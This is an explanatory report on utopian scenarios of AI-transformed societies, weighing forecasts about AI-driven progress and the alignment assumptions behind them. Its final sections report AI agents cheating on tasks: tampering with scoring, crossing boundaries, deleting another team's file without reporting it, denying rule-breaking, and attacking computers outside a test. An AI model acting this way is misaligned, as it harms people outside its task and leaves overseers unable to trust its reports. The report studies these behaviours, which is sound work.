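# Utopian scenarios of societies transformed by AI: what they assume and how to assess them

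## What is a utopian scenario about AI, and who writes them?

A utopian scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) is a concrete account of a future society, built around capable AI, that its author presents as much better than the present. It can be a story, an essay or a plan. In the past few years, the heads of two leading AI companies, a policy specialist at a third, a philosopher, a team of forecasters and a contributor to an internet forum have each written one. Most of these scenarios include material abundance, but they differ on how society gets there, who holds power and what people do all day.

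The definition requires a concrete account because a promise that AI will benefit everyone describes no society and can't be tested. It also lets the author decide whether the society is better, since readers often disagree about that. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the longest and most detailed of the recent scenarios, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", and the team says it wanted to work out events step by step rather than rely on abstractions like doom or utopia. But Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, refers to "our utopian scenario" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. *Plan A* counts as utopian here because it describes a world of cured diseases and general wealth and urges governments to aim for it.

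### Forecast, recommendation, thought experiment

A forecast describes what the author expects, and a recommendation what the author advises. In a thought experiment, the author imagines a future to examine an idea, without necessarily expecting or wanting it.

The AI Futures Project has published both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025 and is not utopian. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary for the 80,000 Hours podcast, superintelligent AI brings about either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The recommendation is *Plan A*, and the team puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, adds a chance of roughly 15% that the world ends in catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and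 national security, he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A recommendation can be sound even if it is unlikely to be adopted, so a critic's essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, challenges the plan as advice. It objects partly that the plan would miss the team's own goals and partly that it would destroy things the critic cares about.

The short story "April 15, 2040" is a thought experiment, not a prediction. In it, a taxpayer asks an AI assistant to prepare a tax return and learns that the assistants of millions of other taxpayers have nearly agreed on a deal with the government to end tax fraud. The author wants to see what happens if AI becomes as good at arranging cooperation as it is at everything else, and admits to not knowing how to define a fair deal in such a case.

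The kind of scenario matters because each kind fails differently. A forecast fails if events contradict it. Advice fails if the recommended steps would not lead to the promised society, or if that society is not worth having, but events cannot refute advice that nobody took. A thought experiment fails if its supposition is incoherent, or if its lesson depends on a detail that the author introduced without comment.

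In practice, authors mix the kinds. Alexander explains that in *Plan A* the authors have the United States make only good choices, while China and everyone else must behave as they believably would. The recommendation therefore depends on a forecast of other countries' reactions, and a reader can accept the advice in principle but reject that forecast. Sometimes the mixture looks accidental. The research project Imagining the Digital Future collected experts' optimistic predictions for 2040, and the futurist Jerome Glenn begins his with "Ideally".

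Every kind of scenario has key assumptions, which are claims that must be true for the good outcome to happen. Some authors state theirs. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) says that he is describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes *right*", a condition on which much of the scenario depends.

### Some vocabulary

In these scenarios, an **AI assistant** answers questions, advises a particular person and acts for them, including in dealings with other people's assistants. In the tax story, most of the negotiating is over before the taxpayer hears about it, and the assistant can sign the agreement on the taxpayer's behalf.

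**Superintelligence** means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The good outcomes in utopian scenarios do not always depend on it. Amodei writes about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies. In *Plan A*, AIs at the level of top human experts produce most of the benefits of the 2030s, while an international agreement forbids anything stronger.

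**Alignment** is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or ought to get. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes it as a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards what "we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling because it exploits their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Aligning a system with what people want "collectively" is difficult because an assistant that serves its owner perfectly may serve the owner's neighbours badly, so it is worth asking whom a system is aligned with.

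An AI system has **corrigibility** if it readily lets the people responsible for it correct it, overrule it or shut it down. This is separate from alignment, because a system with excellent values might still resist a mistaken order that a fully corrigible system would follow. Many researchers value corrigibility because it lets a developer who got the system's values wrong fix them later. Most have treated it as a limit on an AI's other goals. The researcher Max Harms, in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, instead proposes making deference to human control the only goal in training, with no moral values alongside it.

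### From More to the Culture

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island without private property. It comes from the Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". Everyone on the island works six hours a day, which is enough because nobody is idle or wants luxuries. At the end More, speaking as a character in his own book, distinguishes recommending from forecasting when he says that Utopia has many features he would "wish rather than expect" to see in Europe.

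In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, in a country where the state employs everyone until the age of 45 and gives each citizen an equal yearly credit from the national product. Bellamy later insisted that he meant the novel as a serious forecast, and his readers founded clubs across the United States to bring that society about. William Morris was appalled by what he saw as a bureaucratic, machine-like society, and responded with *News from Nowhere* (1890), a pastoral utopia that uses machinery for irksome work but not for work people enjoy doing by hand.

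Every such author has to say who does the unpleasant jobs. More gave the worst of them to slaves, Bellamy offered shorter hours to those who took them on, and Morris gave them to improved machines. Iain M. Banks extended Morris's answer in the Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and in which machines can do all work, including government. The Culture is a civilisation spread among the stars, without money or compulsory work, whose people live for centuries under the care of vastly superior AIs called Minds. Present authors draw directly on this literature. Amodei discusses one of the Culture novels near the end of his essay, and takes his title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about people "all watched over by machines of loving grace".

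### Four hopes, each with its fear

People's hopes for intelligent machines have been fairly constant. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. Their references include the *Argonautica* (a Greek epic from the third century BC), *The Terminator*, and a White House report on AI policy.

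They call the hope for a much longer life *immortality* and pair it with *inhumanity*, the fear of losing one's identity in the process. *Ease* is a life free of work, and the matching fear is *obsolescence*, in which people who no longer have to work are no longer needed. *Gratification* means that AI fulfils one's desires, as a tireless companion might, and the matching fear is *alienation*, in which humans become redundant to each other. *Dominance* is power over others by means of AI, and the matching fear is *uprising*, in which the AI turns on its owners.

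In Cave and Dihal's account, which side of each pair people end up on depends on control. Dihal explains in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would need to fulfil these hopes would also leave them free to refuse. A machine that can run a household or a hospital without supervision has to make its own judgements, and its owner cannot be sure of all of them. Utopian authors therefore cannot treat alignment as a side issue, even when their subject is medicine.

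The scheme fits the recent scenarios well, except on dominance. Nearly all of them include longer lives and freedom from drudgery, but they present dominance as a danger to guard against. Altman does not want superintelligence to be too concentrated in any person, company or country. *Plan A* even has the great powers cap their own economic growth so that neither can outgrow and crush the other.

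Cave and Dihal studied texts, mostly from the English-speaking West, and a hope that recurs in literature may not be widely shared by the public. In a separate survey, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan presented eight such narratives to people in the United Kingdom. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports that a strong majority of the eight narratives aroused more concern than excitement. This should concern utopian writers, since the eight included hopes as well as fears. Cave and Dihal also argue that even narratives that have little to do with the real technology can influence how people build and regulate it.

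### The authors and their interests

People from varied backgrounds write about good futures with AI. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a collection of relevant fiction, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), and runs a project whose writers post draft stories and invite complaints about anything unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine a World* features interviews with the creators of eight imagined futures, all meant to be positive. In one, the quality of life is much better, but inequality persists and AI splits society into media bubbles whose members cannot understand people in the others. *Transparent Horse*, by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, is a speculative history of a peaceful 2040 in which AI designs fusion reactors and nobody bothers to announce the arrival of general intelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who introduces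 his fiction in *Stories*, values the form because it "forces concreteness" about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it.

Six works recur in the rest of this report. They range from a forum post to a policy plan, and their authors have very different things at stake.

"April 15, 2040" is named after the day US tax returns are due. Its author posted it to LessWrong, an internet forum that has long been interested in the risks of advanced AI. A writer has little to gain from such a post, and readers soon responded with long objections.

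Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. The essay describes what AI might do for health, mental health, poverty, peace and the meaning of work. Amodei is unusually open about his conflict of interest. He writes that AI companies that talk about the amazing benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He also thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one has a stake in. He wrote the essay anyway because he believes that fear is not enough to motivate people and that they also need something to fight for. His openness is to his credit, but he still has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic sells the technology whose upside he thinks most people underestimate. His warnings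 also make that technology sound momentous.

Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" followed in June 2025. Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and foresees a 2030s in which intelligence and energy are wildly abundant while people still love their families and swim in lakes. He proposes solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and this second step is close to OpenAI's own business.

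The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the dangers of AI a respectable subject with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that those dangers are past and every practical problem is solved, and asks what would then give human life a point. He has no product to sell, but he has an intellectual stake in questions about the far future, which he has worked on for decades and which many other philosophers consider remote.

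Séb Krier works on AI policy at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he published a sketch of society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2025 he had argued that personal AI agents could bargain on people's behalf over conflicts that now need regulation or go unresolved. His employer would be a natural supplier of such agents.

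*AI 2040: Plan A* appeared in the same month. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and has six authors. In the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors sell no AI, but they have a reputation to protect, because *AI 2027* made them famous for the view that superintelligence is close and dangerous. The plan makes sense only if that view is right. Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. Alexander discloses that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology on which the plan depends.

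An author's interest affects what goes into a scenario, and so does the intended audience. Amodei deliberately avoids uploaded minds and space exploration because a "sci-fi" tone leads people to take the claims less seriously. The *Plan A* team expects humanity to divide up the galaxies, but according to Alexander it moved that material to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared unsettling policymakers in Washington. Neither choice is dishonest, but the society in the main text may be tamer than the one its author expects.

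The six also differ in how much they say about the transition from today's society to the one they imagine. Only the AI Futures Project describes it year by year.

| Work | Author | Genre | Date of the good society | Is the path described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "April 15, 2040" | A LessWrong contributor | Short story, as a thought experiment | 2040 | No; it opens when one negotiation is nearly over |
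| "Machines of Loving Grace" | Amodei, Anthropic | Essay | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Partly; he estimates the speed of progress and assumes that the AI arrives and that things go right |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | Altman, OpenAI | Essay, close to a forecast | The 2030s | In two steps: solve alignment, then spread access |
| *Deep Utopia* | Bostrom, philosopher | Philosophical book, as a thought experiment | None given | No; he supposes that the transition went well |
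| Post-AGI sketch | Krier, Google DeepMind | Short sketch | After AGI | At most in outline |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | Detailed scenario, as a recommendation | The 2030s, with superintelligence in 2040 | Yes, year by year, with technical supplements |

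## How capable must the AI be, and how fast can it change the world?

Amodei, Altman and the AI Futures Project all expect very capable AI to bring enormous gains in health and wealth within about a decade. If the same changes took a century, most of today's readers would not live to see them. Amodei gives the most explicit argument about speed, and an economist has since modeled part of it, so it is the best place to start.

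### From a country of geniuses to a compressed century

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is smarter than Nobel Prize winners and can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer. It takes on tasks that last days or weeks and asks for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and tell human staff which experiments to run. Millions of copies can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses nearly the same definition. His forecasts start from the day such a system exists.

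To work out what the country could achieve, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from adding one more of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is close to zero. He proposes to treat intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

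He lists five things that can hold a project back however clever the people or machines working on it.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
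- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** These include the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks that regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
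- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei treats physical law as the only absolute limit on how fast AI can change the world. He expects the other limits to be strict at first and then to ease as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing cell cultures that replace animal experiments or by helping to redesign the clinical trial system.

He then turns to biology, in which he has professional experience. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, is one example. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known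 about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so a lack of money did not hold them back. And since most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, AIs could pursue many at once.

Ten times the usual rate of progress for 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more and the human lifespan could double to 150. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because experiments and new equipment involve unavoidable delays.

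His reasons for the tenfold figure, which he calls a guess, give it some support, but less than they seem to. Hindsight makes a late discovery seem easier than it was, and a list of late ideas that succeeded leaves out the ones that failed. The forecast also needs a second claim, which he states only briefly: everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. But a gene-editing tool helps patients only after someone has turned it into a treatment and shown that it works in people. If development and testing continue at their present pace, a tenfold increase in discoveries will mostly lengthen the wait for clinical trials.

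Amodei anticipates this objection and argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit of a few extra months of life. A drug with a large effect gets through much faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He assumes the drugs he has in mind would take about one year from start to finish.

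### Altman's abundance

Altman promises more but argues for it more briefly. In his view, intelligence and energy have long been the two fundamental limits on human progress. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". To expand physical production, he suggests that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre production is automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity.

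Amodei treats the speed of the physical world as a limit that will ease slowly, whereas Altman treats it as something automation can overcome. They differ most clearly on particle physics, which Amodei uses as an example of how little intelligence helps without data. Altman imagines that by 2035 we might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting to colonise space the next, but he does not explain where the data would come from.

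Altman's robots would also take time to build. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI, studies how quickly manufacturers have responded to past surges in demand and which components would run out first. It assumes that production would lag even if the robots' capabilities jumped overnight. Altman writes that the rate of progress will be "quite different" *if* the robots can operate the whole supply chain, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take them to become able to do so.

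### What a slow step does to a fast process

Suppose that AI can speed up a share *f* of a process, measured by the time it takes today, and that it makes this share *s* times faster. The remainder, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component helps a whole system.

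A drug programme usually lasts ten years, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). In an illustrative split, laboratory work takes four of those years, and trials in people and official review take six. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, that stage would take about five months and the whole programme 6.4 years, making it about 1.6 times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast AI would shorten the programme only to six years, because the trials and review would still take that long.

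| Share AI can speed up | Overall gain if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time | Speed-up of that share needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | Impossible |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 | Impossible |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | Infinite |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 19 times |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 11 times |

The process can therefore become ten times faster only if at least 90% of it can be sped up, and at exactly 90%, that part would have to take no time.

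The example also shows how much Amodei's forecast depends on his one-year figure for trials. He expects drug developers to need "a few tries", and at one year each these would fit easily within his ten-year window. But the programme in the example would take 6.4 years to deliver its drug. Even if it started on the day powerful AI arrived, too little time would remain to learn from the result and complete a second round.

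Amdahl's law assumes that nobody reorganises the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) tries to measure Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence with a model in which researchers do reorganise it. When AI makes some tasks cheap, they move money to the tasks that remain slow, so the gains are larger than Amdahl's law predicts. Jones notes that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of those became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times as fast in his model, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. If AI can do only half of that non-human work, because the rest consists of things like microscopes, buildings and electricity, the figure in his model falls to 1.44. More money can pay for more clinics but cannot shorten a five-year follow-up, so Amdahl's law may be closer to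 the truth for long trials.

Jones's most useful result is that extending AI to more research tasks keeps speeding up progress, while improving it at the tasks it already does soon stops helping. In his main example, an AI of unlimited skill speeds up progress at most 4 times if it takes on a quarter of the work human researchers do, and at most 225 times if it takes on nine tenths. Even with unlimited skill, it must take on about half of their work to speed up progress tenfold. If it takes on 80%, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines to achieve the same gain.

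These numbers depend on how strongly the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. Jones sets the strength of this effect close to the median of earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific fields. On that assumption, Amodei's compressed century depends less on a mind far beyond human genius than on competent machines that can do nearly every job in the laboratory and the clinic. This makes *Plan A* more plausible, since it relies on expert-level AIs in the 2030s, provided that they can also do hands-on work.

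The same problem arises when researchers combine their results. Jones points out that a person depends on many organs and can die if any one of them fails, so someone cured of cancer may soon die of heart disease or dementia. To double the lifespan, medicine would have to succeed against nearly all the major diseases at about the same time.

Slower progress could still greatly improve people's lives. Jones calculates that if annual productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, though Amodei's generation would not live to see that.

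### Could AI remove the slow steps?

These calculations take the slow steps as given, but a sufficiently capable AI might shorten or replace them. Contributors to a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, make this argument against Amodei, whom they find too cautious. One doubts that anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of his bottlenecks, when AI would put many times more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever spent on it. The discussion also includes a suggestion that humanlike robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster. The boldest contributor expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beats top human experts in 2027 and humanity then goes as fast as it can.

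In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably build still smarter AI, but that this will have less effect than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit what the smarter AI can do. He also writes that "tame is good from a societal perspective", and that the pace he describes is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

The contributors are right that the compressible share is not fixed. But "AI will find a way" is just a promise until somebody explains how, and nobody in the discussion does so for energy on that scale. It is possible to be specific about drugs.

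One way to speed up clinical trials is to test more effective drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect it has to detect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Smaller trials can enroll their patients sooner, but researchers still have to wait for the disease to run its course, which takes days for an infection and years for dementia.

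Another is to have fewer failures. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the approximate share of drugs that pass each phase of testing, using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70% pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, the first real test of whether the drug works, and 25–30% of the remainder pass Phase 3, the large comparison with existing treatment. So only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If AI could choose candidates so well that every drug that proved safe also worked, 70 would pass. That would be at least ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of candidates, without shortening any trial.

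That is the strongest argument for Amodei's forecast, because he forecasts an amount of progress, not the length of a single programme. But it requires AI to predict what a molecule will do in a human body, and the second and third limits he lists himself, data and complexity, make this difficult. Simulating patients is difficult for the same reasons. Before doctors could trust a simulation in place of a trial, they would have to compare its predictions with the results of many real trials.

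Some delays in drug development have nothing to do with biology. In a later interview, Amodei speculated that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this view common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the most significant barrier to progress. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because human imperfections and legal constraints will limit it more than he allows. Some of the delay is deliberate, since drug development is slow partly to make sure that drugs are safe, as Fortune notes. Legislators could accept more risk in exchange for speed, but that decision belongs to them and the public, and Amodei himself writes that an aligned AI would not want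 to break laws to get its way.

### The record in 2026

The past year's results in mathematics and theoretical computer science strongly support the optimists. AI systems have settled many long-standing open problems, several of them famous, and a number of the proofs came in a form that a computer program can check line by line. The compressible share in the formula is close to 100% in these fields, because an AI can propose an argument, find the flaw and try again thousands of times without waiting for a lab experiment or a committee decision. Jones predicted in 2025 that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software design, but might accelerate drug development only modestly.

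Software has turned out to be more complicated. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. It measured output at several stages, from lines of code to finished releases.

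Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes to a program. They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more releases. The bottleneck formula gives the same 30% increase if AI made a little over a third of the work behind a release 2.8 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output is an even poorer substitute for human effort here than Jones's main example assumes, which makes the bottleneck tighter.

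The study also covers four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings. Agents that could review code reliably would also shift the bottleneck. Even so, in the industry where generative AI has advanced furthest, a large gain in one task has so far produced a much smaller gain in finished products.

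A computer can check that a proof is valid, and a valid proof is a finished result. It can also check that a program passes its tests, which shows that the program does what somebody specified, but reviewers and users still have to judge whether the program is worth having.

Medicine is further still from mathematics. Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that with AI, work in early-stage drug development that once took years now takes months. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026, but warns against treating it as an authoritative total. One of the most promising candidates is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week mid-stage trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking the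 drug and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group.

Yet as of October 2026 no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which awaits an FDA decision in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report on a review in a leading journal that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The reviewers find that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but that these candidates run into the same Phase 2 bottleneck as conventional drugs. In the Timmerman Report, a biotech publication, the reviewers say that the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, may not carry over to other problems in drug development. The data available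 on proteins was unusually well suited to AI, and most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps a patient offer far less to learn from.

Some of the delay would remain even with better data. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help with paperwork and statistics but not with the "big stuff" of setting up a late-stage trial and enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

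The missing approvals count for little against Amodei, since a drug now in late trials began its development years ago with much weaker AI. He could add that drug companies have mostly used AI as a tool, whereas he means a virtual biologist that runs the entire research process, and nobody has tested that yet. The stage at which the drugs fail is stronger evidence against him, because they fail there when researchers know too little about human bodies. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, researchers still need living animals to see how several organ systems work together. Martin Borch Jensen, a biotech founder interviewed there, expects AI to stall on questions that need data "we can't scale".

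### Which promises the evidence favours

The evidence best supports promises of results that a machine can check. AI is already producing new mathematics and better algorithms, and expecting it to generate a very large number of candidate molecules is a modest extrapolation from what it does now.

The most credible medical promises involve treatments with large effects that show quickly. A vaccine trial can produce an answer within months because unvaccinated volunteers soon fall ill. Amodei's forecast for infectious disease is therefore more credible than his forecast for Alzheimer's, where a prevention trial has to wait to see whether healthy people develop the disease.

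The doubled lifespan is the weakest of Amodei's predictions, at least on his timetable. No trial can establish within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150. At most, a trial could show that the treatment changes measurable signs of ageing, which doctors would first have to learn to trust. Amodei thinks that finding such signs may be the most important thing still needed. He also points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he grants that those gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, which does not slow ageing.

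Altman's prediction of abundant intelligence deserves more confidence than his prediction of abundant energy. Cheap and plentiful intelligence fits the record of 2026 well. Plentiful energy requires mines, factories, power stations and grids, and the robots that are supposed to build them must be made in factories that do not yet exist.

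## What do these visions take for granted about AI doing what people want?

The faster AI changes the world, the more it matters whether AI does what people want. All six scenarios assume that it will, at least well enough for the good society to last. This assumption is explicit in some and easy to miss in others.

### A condition, a character or a task

Amodei's condition, "if everything goes *right*", includes alignment along with much else. Bostrom supposes that the dangers of the transition are past. Both openly state these assumptions, which limit what their works can support. Amodei's essay can show what people stand to gain from aligned AI, but not that they are likely to get it.

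Fiction can build the assumption that AI does what people want into a character. In "April 15, 2040", the taxpayer hears of the deal late and has to trust that the assistant asked for the right things and did not give too much away. The plot depends on the assistant's loyalty, which is a claim about technology, though readers may accept it as readily as they accept a faithful butler in a novel. Krier's proposal that personal agents bargain on people's behalf depends on the same loyalty.

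Altman and the AI Futures Project treat alignment as work that somebody has to do. Altman puts it first in his two-step plan but gives no date or method. *Plan A* has a schedule, in which the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During those years, many people have access to roughly human-level AIs, and the authors hope these people will make progress on alignment. Towards the end, humans hand most of the remaining problems, including philosophical ones, to the AIs. The authors concede that making AIs competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

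An author who sets a schedule for getting AI to do what people want is open to more criticism than one who makes it a condition. Readers can ask whether ten years would be enough and how anyone would know the work had succeeded.

### Four claims in one word

An author who calls an AI "aligned" may mean any of four things, and an AI can be aligned in one of these senses but not the others.

The most familiar claim is that the system follows its user's intent, including the parts the user did not spell out. For example, someone who asks for the lowest possible tax bill does not usually want invented deductions.

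These visions also assume that AI will keep doing what people want in unfamiliar situations. A system that behaves well in every case its developers tried can still behave badly in one they never thought of. Scenarios set in 2040 depend heavily on this assumption, because nobody has yet been able to train an assistant on a negotiation among millions of other assistants.

An author may also mean that the system is corrigible. *Plan A* needs this more than the other scenarios do, because its ten years of alignment research would achieve little if the AIs resisted researchers' changes. One drawback of corrigibility is that an assistant that others can overrule may be unable to make a binding promise.

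The last claim is that the system gives weight to people other than its user. Amodei relies on this claim when he writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws to get its way. An AI that only obeyed its user might still break laws, because some users would want it to.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to track who gains and who loses. It treats alignment as a relation between the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at the expense of another. The social media feed in Altman's essay, for example, serves its developer at the expense of its users. Krier is among the paper's many authors, so at least one of the scenario writers knows this account well.

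An assistant can satisfy one party and fail another within a single task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the AI safety company Gray Swan asked an AI agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team, which had given it no instructions, was still using. It then finished without filing a report. A survey of user satisfaction would not have detected the problem.

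The four-party account helps locate a failure, but it does not settle how much weight each party's claims should get. Gabriel and colleagues ask that assistants be "appropriately responsive" to competing claims, which leaves much depending on what counts as appropriate. A tenant would have no use for an assistant that argued just as hard for the landlord, but one that ignored the landlord's interests entirely might lie about the tenant's income.

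### How often agents cheat

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a system is trying to do what its user wants, but they can measure how often it cheats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the model should have respected. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times.

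| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even the best of these rates would add up if an assistant did nearly everything for someone. An assistant with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate, the chance would be about 98%. Most of these cheats might be trivial. But assistants that run on the same model probably share its weaknesses, so their errors might not cancel out in a negotiation among millions of them.

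Cheating on small tasks may also be a sign of something worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this argument about Gray Swan's results in a headline quotation. Experiments give it some support, since a model trained to cheat on its tests also misbehaved more in situations unlike those it trained on.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour in July 2026. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 attempts. Some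 models searched the internet for a ready-made solution, and some attacked computers outside the exercise. The institute cautions that none of this proves the models intended to deceive in the way a person might.

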